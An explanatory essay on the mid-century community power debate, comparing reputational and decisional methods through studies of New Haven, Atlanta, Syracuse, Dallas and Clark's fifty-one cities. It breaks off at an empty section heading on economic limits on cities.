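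The creation of the Redevelopment Agency shows how easily credit can be misassigned. Lee told Dahl that the "father" of redevelopment in New Haven was Henry Wells, a fellow political scientist of Dahl's who had explained the new federal law to Lee. The chamber had also urged the mayor in a July 1950 letter to set up an agency, and its newsletter the next month implied that its lobbying had led the aldermen to act. Domhoff sensibly concludes that it is futile to look for a single initiator.

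He also concludes that researchers can rarely use the decisional method until internal documents become available. This seems too pessimistic, since much of his best evidence comes from Dahl's own interviews. Dahl gave them too little weight. Griswold, Rostow, Taylor and Logue all said things in the late 1950s that conflict with his account. When Dahl asked one businessman whether the important decisions had come before the official start, the man said they had and described the chamber's role.

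Documents also represent some participants better than others. A chamber of commerce keeps minutes and publishes a newsletter, while slum tenants may leave hardly any record of what they wanted. Stone and Whelan warn that much of local politics rests on tacit understandings that are rarely written down.

### Setting the aims and carrying them out

Domhoff concludes that the bank and Yale "ruled" New Haven while Lee and Logue "governed" it. The distinction is useful because records of who proposed, negotiated and signed a policy mostly list the people who carried it out, whether or not they chose it. Planners and business leaders had settled the main aims for Oak Street before Lee took office.

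But "ruled" also implies that the bank and Yale would have won even if the mayor had wanted something else, when in fact he shared their main aims. Lee had been an alderman from 1939 to 1949, had worked for the chamber and then for Yale, and told the chamber's officers in 1953 that he agreed with their programme. By Dahl's test, a group shows its power only where others oppose it. The sale of the site to the bank is a small case that meets this test, but nobody knows what would have happened if Lee had refused to clear Oak Street.

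## Whether the method chosen determines the power structure found

As the dispute over New Haven shows, researchers can use the decisional method and reach different conclusions. Across many cities, though, researchers who asked about reputations tended to find a few people in charge, while those who followed decisions tended to find that power was dispersed. By the mid-1960s there were enough studies to compare the results, and the sociologist John Walton tallied some of them.

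### Walton's reviews

Walton published two articles on the subject in 1966. For "Substance and Artifact" he reviewed 33 studies of 55 communities, a figure that Given and Mitchell give in their own study of two small Ohio towns. He sorted the power structures into four classes:

- pyramidal, where a single cohesive group leads
- factional, where at least two lasting factions compete
- coalitional, where leadership passes between changing alliances from issue to issue
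- amorphous, where there is no lasting pattern of leadership

Only the pyramidal class fits elite theory. The coalitional class is the closest to pluralism.

An artifact, in Walton's title, is a finding that comes from the measuring procedure. His other article, "Discipline, Method and Community Power", also considered the researcher's academic training. Rice quotes Walton's summary that an investigator's discipline tends to determine his method, which in turn tends to determine "the image of the power structure" that results. Sociologists mostly used the reputational method and reported concentrated power, while political scientists mostly used the decisional method and reported dispersed power.

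Researchers' discipline could influence which method they choose without that method influencing what they find. Sociologists, for example, might prefer the reputational method even if another method would have led them to the same power structure.

Walton's 55 communities are also weaker evidence than 55 separate studies would be, because some of his 33 studies covered several towns, and one researcher's habits of judgment could affect the findings for all of them. His results also depend on which 33 studies he used. Given and Mitchell cite a tally of more than 559 studies of community power, though many of those may have contained nothing that Walton could classify.

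### The recounts

Other researchers soon repeated the exercise. Several, including James Curtis and John Petras in 1970, put "the sociology of knowledge" in their titles. The term means the study of how people's social position affects what they believe.

*Interdisciplinary Variations in the Perception of Power* (Dickens, Lacy and colleagues, 1976) summarises Michael Aiken's analysis of 57 studies, which found that sociologists were strongly inclined to use the reputational method alone. The correlation between using it alone and finding a pyramid was 0.38, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. If half the studies had used only the reputational method and half had found a pyramid, that correlation would mean pyramids in 69 per cent of the reputational-only studies and 31 per cent of the others. Guessing each study's finding from its method would then give the wrong answer nearly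 a third of the time.

In 1968 Claire Gilbert, who had published an analysis of 166 communities the year before, reported findings similar to Aiken's. Both saw an association between a study's method and the power structure it found. Terry Clark and three colleagues disagreed the same year, holding that neither discipline nor method was related to what power studies found. Their conclusion rejects the second link in Walton's chain, between method and finding, but not the first, between discipline and method, so the first is the safer of the two.

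Counts of much the same literature can differ because coders have to judge what each study found. Dahl, for example, found four patterns of leadership in New Haven at one time or another, so a coder who had to put his study in only one of Walton's classes could justify at least two choices.

The coder may also be recording an author's vocabulary. Rice quotes Robert Presthus, who studied two small towns, as saying that sociologists found monopoly and called it elitism, while political scientists found oligopoly (control by a few) and called it pluralism. If Presthus is right, a coder who relied on the authors' labels would find a strong association between discipline and power structure even if the towns were much alike.

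Michael Nelson questioned the validity of these secondary analyses in *Social Forces* in 1974, and the problem is serious. It would help if two coders classified each town from a description of the evidence that left out the author's name, method and conclusions.

### Can a method create its own result?

The choice of method might determine the power structure a researcher finds. A reputational researcher ends up with one list of names for the whole town, which looks like a single group. A decisional researcher who studies schools, urban renewal and party nominations ends up with three lists. These will differ to some extent in almost any city, because school officials deal with schools and party officials with nominations.

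According to Rice's summary, L. Vaughn Blankenship described how pluralists and elitists each accused the other of using methods that determined what they found. Pluralists could say that the elitists had defined power as structured from the start, asked questions that limited how many people anyone could name, and talked mostly to businessmen. Elitists could answer that a researcher who looks at processes instead of structures will naturally find no structure.

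These biases are real, but they do not fully determine what a study finds. The reputational studies of San José, Seattle and Bristol found no single ruling group. Merelman, in *On the Neo-Elitist Critique of Community Power*, names Robert Agger, Daniel Goldrich and Bert Swanson's *The Rulers and the Ruled* (1964) as another exception to the rule that each method leads to its own conclusion. *The Rulers and the Ruled* classified four American communities by how widely people shared political power and whether leaders competed with one another, and the communities did not all fall into the same category.

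*Community Power and Community Mobilization* places 31 American communities, all previously the subject of decision-making studies, on a scale from concentrated to diffuse power. Such studies therefore do not always find dispersed power. The label "decision-making study" may cover more than the strict decisional method, though, so the method probably varied somewhat across the 31 communities.

### Researchers who expect a certain answer

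Researchers may choose their method to suit the conclusion they want. According to Dickens and colleagues, the political scientist David Ricci thought that scholars who want to portray politics unfavourably choose the reputational or positional method, and that those who want to defend politics choose the decisional one.

Dickens and colleagues noticed that Ricci had stated this as fact without testing it. They gave 16 statements about power to staff and graduate students in four departments at the University of Kansas, and scored each person from pluralist to elitist. The table divides everyone at about the middle of the scores.

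| Department | More pluralist half | More elitist half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sociology | 11 | 25 |
| Political science | 22 | 5 |
| Philosophy | 9 | 10 |
| Economics | 11 | 12 |

Guessing "pluralist" for each of the 63 sociologists and political scientists would produce 30 mistakes, while guessing from each person's department would produce 16. The size of the town where a respondent grew up and the parents' occupations made no clear difference.

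The survey shows a large gap between two departments, but it is weak evidence for Ricci's claim. The sample was not random, as Dickens and colleagues acknowledge. Only 27 of the 62 political scientists returned the questionnaire, compared with nearly nine in ten of the sociologists. The survey also used "elitist" to mean only more elitist than others in the sample. And by 1976 the dispute was more than twenty years old, so the respondents may have learned their opinions from its literature. To show that researchers' expectations lead them to their methods, we would want to know what they believed before they chose a method.

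The division by discipline also had prominent exceptions. Dickens and colleagues list David Riesman, Talcott Parsons, Daniel Bell and Seymour Martin Lipset among the sociologists who leaned towards pluralism.

Ricci's explanation only partly conflicts with the first. A method can suit a researcher's expectations only if it favours one answer, so scholars who choose a method for that reason are relying on the bias that Walton suspected. Expectations could also affect findings independently of the method if researchers read the same evidence differently, as Dahl and Domhoff did with the New Haven interviews.

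### Different methods in different kinds of city

Researchers did not assign methods to cities at random. Domhoff writes that sociologists used Hunter's approach in dozens of new places, while a few sceptical political scientists studied the cities near their universities. If the two groups studied different kinds of town, Walton's pattern could have appeared even if both reported accurately.

In the invented figures below, the method has no effect. Power is concentrated in 80 per cent of towns with one big employer and in 20 per cent of towns with many employers, and every researcher gets the right answer. But most of the reputational studies cover towns with one big employer.

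| Towns | Method | Studied | Concentrated power found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One big employer | Reputational | 40 | 32 (80%) |
| One big employer | Decisional | 10 | 8 (80%) |
| Many employers | Reputational | 10 | 2 (20%) |
| Many employers | Decisional | 40 | 8 (20%) |
| All towns | Reputational | 50 | 34 (68%) |
| All towns | Decisional | 50 | 16 (32%) |

The correlation of 0.36 in the last two rows is almost as high as Aiken's, but it comes entirely from the choice of towns. Type of town is a confounder, meaning that it is related to both the method and the finding and makes one seem to cause the other. Someone who saw only those two rows would wrongly conclude that the reputational method doubles the chance of finding an elite.

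The remedy is to compare methods within each type of town, but this leaves few cases in each group. Two methods, two types of town and Walton's four classes make 16 combinations, so his 55 communities would average 3.4 per combination.

#### Did the cities differ in the right way?

Population size is an obvious possible confounder. Three sets of researchers mentioned by Given and Mitchell studied small rural communities, and all reported that a few influential people controlled many areas of local life. *Community structure and leadership structure*, a comparison of 39 communities, found that leadership was significantly less centralised in places with more people. But it also concluded that demographic characteristics in general were poor predictors of leadership structure.

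Size can explain Walton's pattern only if the reputational studies also covered more of the small places. A correlation between size and leadership doesn't show that they did. Size also doesn't explain the most famous pair of studies. Atlanta had about twice as many people as New Haven in 1950, so if size were the explanation, Hunter should have been the one to find dispersed power.

Atlanta and New Haven differed in other ways, and pluralists sometimes relied on this. In *Power Structure Research* (Who Rules America?), Domhoff says that when a study of Dallas reached the same conclusion by all three methods, pluralists replied that Southern cities, especially Atlanta and Dallas, were unique. They may be right, but if Atlanta was unusual, Hunter may have described it correctly, and they can no longer blame his method for his conclusion.

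Merelman, citing Walton, thought that differences in the arenas researchers had examined explained only part of the association between the method used and the power structure found. This seems the most reasonable reading of the evidence, though nobody has shown how much of the association those differences explain.

### Anton's argument that both could be right

Thomas Anton's *Power, Pluralism, and Local Politics* (1963), which predates Walton's count, argues that the two schools were studying different things and that each chose techniques to suit its own subject. The reputational school, which came mainly from sociology, sees a community as a system of action and looks for the structure of political roles through which it sets policy. The pluralist school, which came mainly from political science, sees a collection of individuals and tries to measure how much power each has.

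Suppose that 27 proposals succeed in a town over nine years. The town's main bank has three presidents in that time, each of whom gets three proposals through. Nine other people get two through each. Two researchers count these successes correctly. One scores individuals, finds that nobody is behind more than three of the 27, or 11 per cent, and reports that power is widely dispersed. The other scores roles and finds that the bank's president is behind nine, or a third, and that no other role comes close.

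The two sides also defined power differently. Dickens and colleagues trace one definition to the German sociologist Max Weber, for whom power was the chance of realising one's will even against resistance. By this definition, a banker who would very likely win a fight has power even if the fight never takes place. Dahl's followers wanted to see power in use. Scott later makes a similar point, saying that reputational research is increasingly thought to reveal only images of power.

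Anton's argument explains how honest researchers could keep misunderstanding each other, and it is a useful warning against treating every difference between two studies as an error. But it resolves less of their disagreement than it seems to. Hunter's informants named individuals, and he had to infer the roles. More importantly, Hunter claimed that officials carried out what businessmen had already decided. This is a claim about decisions, so a decisional study of Atlanta could have contradicted it. Anton himself doubted that the pluralist method, then the more popular one, was adequate, and he saw problems common to both methods.

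### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Another count of published studies is unlikely to settle the question, because most of them differ from one another in researcher, method and city all at once. It would be better to study the same city and change only the researcher or only the method. The table shows what each explanation predicts if it is the only one that applies.

| Explanation | One team uses both methods in the same city | Teams with opposite expectations use one method there |
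| --- | --- | --- |
| The method creates the result | Results differ | Results agree |
| Expectations affect how researchers read the evidence | Results agree | Results differ |
| Researchers used the methods in different kinds of city | Results agree | Results agree |
| The methods measure different things | Results differ | Results agree |

The first and last explanations make the same predictions, so researchers would have to follow up the people on whom the methods disagree. Suppose informants say a banker gets his way on school spending, but the files show he asked for a smaller budget five years in a row and lost each time. His reputation is then wrong, at least about schools. But if informants say nobody proposes a school budget without consulting him first, and the files show no proposal that he opposed, the two methods have found different parts of the same power structure.

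The teams also have to work at the same time. Rice notes that M. Kent Jennings found pluralism in Atlanta where Hunter had found elitism, but Jennings went there some years later, so the city may have changed as well as the method. The teams should also agree beforehand on what counts as concentrated power. Otherwise, they could collect identical facts and one could report a monopoly while another reported an oligopoly.

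## Several methods in one city, one method in many cities

Several research teams compared methods within a single city. *Locating Leaders in Local Communities* (1963), by Linton Freeman, Thomas Fararo, Warner Bloomberg and Morris Sunshine, reports one of the most thorough of these comparisons, made in Syracuse, New York. The same team drew up all the lists of leaders, so only the method changed from list to list.

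### Different lists of leaders in Syracuse

The Syracuse team ranked people by how many community decisions they took part in, their reputation for influence, their formal position in the city's major organisations, and their activity in voluntary associations. The first ranking covered 39 decisions, an unusually large number.

*Identification of Minority Community Leadership for Involvement in Transportation Project Planning* (Guseman and Hall, 1977) tabulated comparisons of this kind for Texas highway planners. In Syracuse, only 33 per cent of the people with a reputation for influence were also leaders by participation, and the same share of leaders by participation had a reputation for influence. The lists based on reputation and formal position overlapped much more with each other than either did with the list based on participation.

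Freeman and his colleagues concluded that the methods had found different kinds of leader:

- *Institutional leaders* headed the largest businesses, public bodies and other organisations. They had reputations and positions, but most of them took little direct part in decisions.
- *Effectors* did the work of getting decisions made and carried out. Many were government officials or employees of the institutional leaders.
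- *Activists* held office in clubs and voluntary associations and gave a lot of time to civic affairs, but had no major organisation behind them.

The team also tried crediting the head of each organisation with what its members did, and the resulting list came much closer to the reputational and positional ones. If a bank's vice president sits on the planning committee, a record of participants lists only him, while informants may name only the bank's president. In Hunter's Atlanta, the chairman of Coca-Cola likewise left local committees to his subordinates.

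This explains much of the mismatch, but it doesn't show who was in charge. The vice president might be following instructions, or using his own judgement while the president pays no attention. To find out, a researcher would need cases where the two wanted different things.

### Measuring the overlap of two lists

"Overlap" can mean several things, and the choice of definition matters when the lists differ in length. Suppose a reputational list has 40 names, a decisional list has 10, and 8 people are on both.

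| Measure | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of reputed leaders who are decisional leaders | 8/40 | 20% |
| Share of decisional leaders who are reputed leaders | 8/10 | 80% |
| Share of everyone on either list who is on both | 8/42 | 19% |
| Share of the largest possible overlap | 8/10 | 80% |

A critic of the reputational method could correctly report that four-fifths of the 40 reputed leaders had no part in the decisions, and a defender could correctly report that the method identified four-fifths of the 10 people who did. But because only 10 people took part, no more than 25 per cent of the reputed leaders could have been among them.

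*An Integrative Analysis of Voluntary Associational Leadership and Reputational Influence* (1965) compared people reputed to be influential with the officers of voluntary groups in four towns. It sensibly reported the largest possible overlap between them as well as the actual overlap.

Some overlap will occur by chance. If researchers drew lists of a and b names at random from N candidates, they could expect

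a × b / N

names in common. With 200 people active in the city's affairs, that is 40 × 10 / 200 = 2, so an overlap of 8 is impressive. With only 50 active people, it is 40 × 10 / 50 = 8, and the two methods agree no better than chance. A researcher therefore has to say who could plausibly have been on the lists. Using the whole adult population for N would make almost any overlap look like a triumph.

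Decisional lists also depend on how many decisions a person must have influenced to be included. According to Hoffmann-Lange, 27 of Dahl's 50 top leaders in New Haven had successfully influenced only one decision. If Dahl had required two successes, his list would have shrunk to 23, and its overlap with any other list would probably have changed.

### New York towns, Atlanta and Dallas

Robert Presthus compared reputation for power with participation in five decisions in each of two small New York towns, which he called Edgewood and Riverview. The list of people reputed to be powerful and the list of participants overlapped by 43 per cent in Edgewood and 64 per cent in Riverview. The percentages were the same whichever list was used as the base, so the two lists in each town must have been equally long.

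That was not true everywhere. The table gives some of the other results that Guseman and Hall collected.

| Community | Reputed leaders who were also decisional leaders | Decisional leaders who were also reputed leaders | Decisions studied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Syracuse | 33% | 33% | 39 |
| Edgewood | 43% | 43% | 5 |
| Riverview | 64% | 64% | 5 |
| Bennington | 35% | 85% | 3 |
| Oberlin | 19% | 75% | 12 |
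| Metroville | 88% | 100% | 23 |
| Farmdale | 94% | 100% | 14 |

In Oberlin, a college town in Ohio, the reputational list was about four times as long as the list it was compared with. Even if every name on the shorter list had also been on the reputational list, the shared names would have made up only about 25 per cent of the reputational list, so the actual 19 per cent is weaker evidence of the method's failure than it looks. The relative length comes from dividing 75 per cent by 19 per cent, which works because both percentages have the number of shared names as their numerator.

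Different methods don't always identify the same leaders in a community. In ten of the 18 communities for which Guseman and Hall give a single figure, at least half of the reputed leaders were also decisional leaders, but in the other eight, fewer than half were. These figures don't support Rice's suggestion that different methods tend to give similar results when researchers use them together. Rice cites L. Vaughn Blankenship, who found "considerable overlap" between reputation and action in two small communities in New York State.

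The agreement is better in the other direction. In 13 of 16 communities, at least half of the decisional leaders also had a reputation for influence. So people prominent in decisions usually gain a reputation for influence, though many people with that reputation are absent from the decisions studied.

Studying too few decisions seems to explain at most a small part of why researchers missed reputed leaders. In the nine communities where researchers covered at least 12 decisions, an average of 59 per cent of reputed leaders turned up in those decisions, compared with 49 per cent in the nine communities where they covered eight or fewer. Syracuse, where researchers covered the most decisions, had one of the lower figures.

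Which team did the research may matter more. Four of the communities, including Metroville and Farmdale, come from *The Rulers and the Ruled*, and in all four every decisional leader was also a reputed leader. This raises the question of whether the team drew up the two lists independently.

#### The disputed result in Atlanta

M. Kent Jennings followed three decisions in Atlanta and found that between 40 and 58 per cent of the reputed leaders took part in each. These figures are for single decisions, so they aren't comparable with those in the table. The share who took part in at least one of the three could be anywhere from 58 to 100 per cent.

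Rice reads this study as evidence of pluralism, while Domhoff thinks it supports Hunter. The overlap can't settle their disagreement, because Atlanta's reputed leaders would be on both lists whether they always acted together or split into rival groups that took turns winning. Jennings's figures are good evidence against the claim that Hunter's informants named people who had nothing to do with decisions, but they don't show that these people formed the dominant group, as Hunter also claimed.

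#### Three methods in Dallas

According to Domhoff, all three methods agreed in Carol Thometz's 1963 study of Dallas. If he is right, the result is valuable, because most comparisons used only two methods.

The agreement is stronger evidence if the three parts were independent of each other. Rice lists Dallas among the cities where researchers used the reputational approach. If a researcher first asks informants to name leaders, then looks up those leaders' posts and asks them about decisions, the results will tend to match the first list. Drawing up each list separately would be a stronger test.

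### What agreement and disagreement can prove

Lists from different methods can agree because researchers built one from the other. According to Hoffmann-Lange, researchers in most decisional studies start with people in important positions, remove those who took no part in the decisions, and add others named in interviews. Any overlap between position and participation then comes partly from this starting point. Informants may also name a bank president as powerful just because they know his position.

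This makes the close agreement between position and reputation less informative than it seems. In the small Ohio town that Given and Mitchell called Riverview (not Presthus's Riverview), all six reputed influentials held posts in local banks, businesses or the hospital. Those posts may have given them influence or only a reputation for it.

A low overlap between the leaders identified by different methods doesn't prove that one of the methods failed. Guseman and Hall studied East Side, their name for a black neighbourhood in a large Texas city, where residents were fighting the widening of a freeway. They interviewed 70 residents and 20 activists. Only 20 per cent of the leaders in the freeway dispute were also reputed leaders.

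The activists' reasons for joining help to explain the gap. Some were protecting their own interests, while others were less affected but saw themselves as spokesmen for neighbours who could not easily speak for themselves. A person who goes to every meeting because the freeway would run through his home may belong on a list of participants, but we wouldn't expect his neighbours to name him as a leader in general. Guseman and Hall's study also covered only the freeway decision, and one decision is a very small sample.

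The people on only one list can show why the lists disagree. If most of them head organisations whose staff took part, Freeman's explanation fits. If most are people informants remember from old disputes, the reputations are probably out of date.

### Clark's fifty-one cities

To explain why power is more concentrated in some cities than in others, a researcher needs to study enough cities to separate the effects of size, industry and form of government. The sociologist Terry Clark therefore designed a much shorter study that he could repeat in 51 American cities, and published the results in 1968.

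In each city, interviewers questioned eleven people in fixed positions. They included the mayor, the chairmen of the two parties, the editor of the main newspaper, the head of the largest bank and the president of the chamber of commerce. The questions covered four issue areas: urban renewal, the election of the mayor, air pollution and the federal anti-poverty programme. For each one, the interviewers asked

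- who had initiated action
- who had supported it
- who had opposed it
- how the sides had bargained, and who tended to prevail
- what the outcome was.

Clark called this an "ersatz" decisional method. It used the decisional method's questions but relied on a few informants' answers instead of a full reconstruction.

His index of decentralisation was based on the number of major actors, counting anyone active in several issue areas only once. Suppose each of a city's four issue areas has six major actors. The city has six actors in all if the same people appear in every area, but 24 if nobody appears twice, which makes it much more decentralised.

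Other researchers can calculate the index in the same way, without deciding whether a city "looks" pluralist. But it gives every major actor the same weight, so a city where one person dominates 23 others would score as more decentralised than a city where six equals share power.

Clark's *Comparative Study of Community Decision-Making* combined the answers about decisions with data on each city's population, government and spending. This let him ask which kinds of city had decentralised power, and whether decentralisation affected what a city did.

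#### Decentralised cities spent more

Clark had expected decentralised cities to spend less and do less urban renewal, reasoning that more people can block a proposal when power is dispersed. He found instead that the more decentralised cities had higher general spending and more urban renewal.

To explain this, Clark distinguished "fragile" decisions from others. An unfamiliar measure, such as adding fluoride to the water, can easily fail if a few people raise doubts, so centralised leadership may help it pass. A budget is less fragile because officials can divide it so that each group gets something it wants. Total spending then rises with the number of groups.

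This explanation is plausible for the budget but less convincing for urban renewal, which often required demolishing one group's homes for another group's benefit. Clark also arrived at it after seeing the result, so it needed a test on new data.

Renewal spending could also increase measured decentralisation, even if power was no more dispersed than elsewhere when the city decided to spend the money. A large renewal programme creates an agency and an advisory committee, and it draws in contractors who want work and residents who want to stay where they are. Informants asked about renewal then have more actors to name. To separate these possibilities, a researcher would need to measure decentralisation before the programme began.

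### Other large samples

Amos Hawley had reached a very different result in 1963 without asking anyone to name influential people. He used census data to calculate the share of each city's workforce who were managers, officials and proprietors. He reasoned that people in these occupations hold the positions that give power, so a small share means concentrated power. Cities with a small share were more successful at urban renewal.

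Hawley's measure is easy to obtain and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but it measures power only very indirectly. A factory town has few managers relative to workers, and it may also have more old, poor housing that qualifies for renewal. Hawley's measure could then predict renewal even if power had no effect on it. So his result is weak evidence against Clark's.

Michael Aiken's results agreed better with Clark's. Aiken compared the use of federal programmes, such as public housing and urban renewal, in 31 communities that he had rated on a scale from concentrated to diffuse power. Those with more diffuse power tended to do better at obtaining federal help. His ratings were independent of Clark's informants because he based them on case studies by many researchers, but they relied on how he interpreted those studies.

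Claire Gilbert's analysis of 166 communities also used published studies. This gave her a large sample without new fieldwork and let her look for trends over several decades. However, the sample included only towns that researchers had chosen to visit, and their reports left out anything they didn't think worth recording. Gilbert could not ask informants in all 166 places the same question.

Urban renewal may also be a poor test of what power structures do in general. A thesis by Hartling found that the characteristics associated with innovation varied with a city's population and the type of innovation. Among cities of 50,000 to 99,999 people, no structural characteristic was strongly related to whether a city applied for outside funding. Hartling also distinguishes a city's decision to apply from its success in getting the money. The distinction matters because an application can receive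 help that has little to do with the city's power structure, as when a friendly senator helped New Haven's application through.

### What a few informants can miss

Even if every informant is honest, eleven people may not know about everyone who mattered. Suppose a tenants' association had a real effect on a renewal plan, but any given informant has only a 10 per cent chance of mentioning it. If the informants answer independently, the probability that all eleven leave it out is

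0.9¹¹ ≈ 0.31

With 50 informants, the probability falls to about 0.005. If another city has an equally important association but its newspaper covers tenants' affairs well, each informant might have a 30 per cent chance of mentioning it. The probability that all eleven omit it would be only 0.02. The second city will tend to look more decentralised because its informants are better informed, even though the two associations have the same influence.

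In practice the informants wouldn't be independent. Mayors, bankers and newspaper editors talk to one another and may overlook the same people, so the risk is probably greater than this calculation suggests. Clark asked about particular events, which is better than asking who has influence in general. But the answers were still reports from people he had chosen for their positions, and no one checked each answer against minutes or the other side's account.

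Doing that checking in every city would have taken far more work. Clark's design called for 561 interviews (51 × 11). Interviewing fifty people in each city, as Dahl's team did in New Haven, would have taken 2,550, plus the time to read the records. A smaller check would have been to reconstruct the decisions fully in five or six of the 51 cities. If the short interviews had ranked those cities in the same order as the full reconstructions, we could trust the results for the other cities more.

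#### Ranking organisations in Oklahoma City

In *An Empirical Method for the Study of Community Power*, Wagner, Viney and colleagues (1966) proposed an even simpler method. They asked 30 judges in Oklahoma City to rank ten groups, such as the city government, the newspapers and broadcasters, the churches and the chamber of commerce, by their influence on each of four issues. Most large American cities have the same ten kinds of group, so researchers could compare rankings across cities. Wagner and colleagues also found that judges were more willing to rank organisations than individuals.

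To see whether the same groups were influential on every issue, they calculated Kendall's coefficient of concordance, W. With m issues and n groups,

W = 12S / [m²(n³ − n)]

where S is found by adding up each group's ranks across the issues, subtracting the average total, squaring the differences and adding them together. W is 1 if the order is identical on every issue and 0 if the rank totals are all equal. In Oklahoma City, S was 880, so

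W = (12 × 880) / (16 × 990) ≈ 0.67

This is fairly high, and Wagner and colleagues took it as support for a perceived power elite. But W measures only how consistent the order is. Ten groups with almost equal influence would give W = 1 if they were always ranked in the same order. The city government and the news media also tied for the highest overall position, which doesn't look much like rule by one business group.

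Racial integration reduced W considerably; without that issue, W would have been 0.86. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, ranked second on integration and ninth on each of the other three issues. A researcher who happened to choose only those three would have found a much more stable hierarchy. Wagner and colleagues recognised that they had not chosen the issues at random, and that someone still had to check whether the judges were right.

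### Studying the ties between leaders

Edward Laumann and Franz Pappi combined methods differently in a small West German town, which they called Altneustadt. They first asked people in important positions about their business, social and political contacts, then compared the resulting network with the sides people took in several local disputes. Such a study can show whether leaders are allies or enemies, which the rankings that Wolfinger criticised cannot.

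The study still covered only one town, and close contacts don't by themselves show who influenced whom. Two shopkeepers may talk often because they already agree, so the comparison with actual disputes was essential.

Laumann and David Knoke later applied a similar approach to American national politics. As Hoffmann-Lange describes it, they used congressional testimony, newspapers and lobbyist registers to list organisations active in energy and health policy. They asked experts for more names, and added any organisation with at least five nominations. About three-quarters of the participants were private organisations, but government bodies were at the centre of both networks.

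In both fields, the main actors were organisations rather than individuals. Freeman's team had found in Syracuse that lists agreed better when it credited the head of each organisation with its members' activity. Laumann and Knoke avoided that step by treating the organisations themselves as the participants. Their method was better suited to finding out which organisations worked together than who inside each one decided its aims.

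## The political stakes of the dispute and why it faded

If Hunter was right about Atlanta, voters there had much less say over their city than they probably thought. Dahl's account of New Haven implied that elections could keep officials responsive even where wealth was very unequal. Each side suspected the other of letting politics affect its research.

### What pluralists thought was at stake

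Dahl argued that nobody had properly tested elite theory, and that nobody could disprove it as it stood. He also suspected that evidence had little to do with the theory's appeal, and that people liked it because it was simple and dramatic and made them feel like insiders.

Dahl was also worried about democracy itself. In *Further Reflections on "The Elitist Theory of Democracy"* (1966), he recalled that Pareto, Michels and Mosca had called popular rule impossible, and that popular governments had failed to emerge or survive in Russia, Italy, Germany and Spain. He thought people who believed in democracy could not answer this with slogans and had to explain how democracy worked in large modern countries, where leaders inevitably have more influence than other citizens. An unproven claim that a hidden elite ruled American cities would make democracy harder to explain.

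Domhoff replies that Dahl made a dispute about substance look like an argument about method. He also says that mainstream scholars thought elections, free speech and competing parties made domination by business impossible, so they treated power as pluralistic by definition. This second charge is unfair to Dahl, who had said what evidence would show that a city had a ruling elite. The first is partly right, since the literature on judges, cut-offs and overlapping lists makes it easy to lose sight of Atlanta's voters. But the two sides could not settle the substance without agreeing on what counted as evidence.

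Activists found the study of power structures useful even though the two sides disagreed about whether an elite ruled the country. In 1965 Jack Minnis of the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee, a civil rights organisation, wrote a pamphlet called "The Care and Feeding of Power Structures". According to Domhoff, activists used it to work out which northern banks and other companies had money in segregationist businesses in the South, and then picketed them. Students at Columbia, Harvard and Yale later wrote similar studies of their own universities.

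### The charge that pluralists excused inequality

The best-known attack on the pluralists' politics is Walker's *A Critique of the Elitist Theory of Democracy* (1966). The title is confusing because Walker used "elitist" for Dahl, Polsby and other political scientists who denied that a single elite ruled. He called them elitist because, in their view of democracy, rival leaders make policy and ordinary citizens mostly just vote for one of them.

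Walker argued that this view had quietly changed the purpose of democracy. Earlier writers such as John Stuart Mill valued political participation because it made people more capable and responsible. Supporters of the newer theory instead valued stability and efficient government. Walker feared that political scientists who accepted it would become "sophisticated apologists for the existing political order".

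Walker also objected to how they interpreted silence. Polsby had argued that researchers shouldn't assume that quiet citizens, especially poor ones, have grievances unless they express them. Walker answered with the example of Black Americans, whom violence had long kept out of ordinary politics. He argued that many were cynical about the choices politics offered them, and that it would be absurd to call this satisfaction.

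Dahl replied in the same issue of the journal. He said that Walker had mistaken description for approval, and that a researcher can find that most people take little part in politics without recommending it. Dahl called American rates of participation "deplorably low" and agreed that alienation was widespread among poor and Black Americans. He also pointed out that he had once set out eight conditions for full democracy and written that no organisation of more than a handful of people had ever met them. But he didn't think more participation was always an improvement, since turnout had risen sharply in Germany just before the Weimar Republic collapsed.

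Walker had speculated that low voting might go together with high crime or suicide rates because the same frustration could cause all of them. Dahl asked Edward Tufte to check the suicide rates of the American states, and they were slightly higher where turnout was higher, with a correlation of 0.24 for presidential elections and 0.34 for off-year elections. This is only weak evidence against Walker's guess, because comparing states doesn't tell us whether the people who killed themselves had voted.

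Dahl's reply deals well with the charge that he approved of apathy, but less well with Walker's complaint that political scientists had neglected social movements, even though laws like the Civil Rights Act of 1964 were hard to explain without them. Dahl answered that well-defined social movements were comparatively rare in the United States, and that it was "too early to tell" how much attention political scientists would give to the civil rights movement. He thought that would depend largely on how long the movement lasted. This was a strange reason to wait, since the movement had by then already helped to change federal law.

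### New Haven as a model for the country

Pluralists offered their theory and method as a model for studying state, national and even international politics, as Schumaker (1991) recalls in a preface to the 2020 reissue of *Critical Pluralism, Democratic Performance, and Community Power*. According to *Neo-Pluralism*, Dahl claimed in his 1967 textbook on American government, *Pluralist Democracy in the United States*, that having many centres of power restrained the powerful, encouraged consent and helped people settle conflicts peacefully.

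Generalizing from New Haven to the whole country means assuming that people elsewhere also agreed on the fundamentals. Dahl thought all the major groups in New Haven shared a system of beliefs, which kept their conflicts small and temporary. Stone and Whelan say he assumed this more than he tested it. They add that he and other pluralists expected rising incomes and education to lead more people to adopt middle-class values.

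Riots broke out in the Black neighbourhoods of several large cities in 1964 and 1965, and in New Haven itself in 1967, while Lee was still mayor. They were strong evidence against a broad consensus, and they suggested that a study of nominations, schools and urban renewal could miss some of the most serious grievances in a city. They were not evidence of a hidden elite, however. Walker didn't even think the earlier riots had clear political aims, and blamed them on tensions that political leaders had left unresolved.

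In 1970, Michael Parenti made a related point about Newark, where landlords, the mayor, the city council, the courts and the police had all opposed modest demands from poor Black residents. Parenti argued that it made no difference to those residents whether one elite or several competing groups held power over them. This is a better objection to pluralism than the claim that a secret group was in charge, because pluralists could be right that a city has many independent centres of power and poor residents could still lose to all of them.

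*The Post-Behavioral Revolution in Community Power* (Clun, 1972), a spoof of the anti-pluralists apparently written under a pen name, quotes Parenti's argument to make fun of it. Clun jokes that on some campuses it now took courage to express a pluralist thought. He finds an easier target in Shin'ya Ono, who held that nobody could challenge pluralism on purely empirical grounds. Dahl had complained that elite theory was impossible to disprove, and Ono, one of his critics, said much the same about pluralism as a reason to look beyond empirical research.

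### Economic limits on cities

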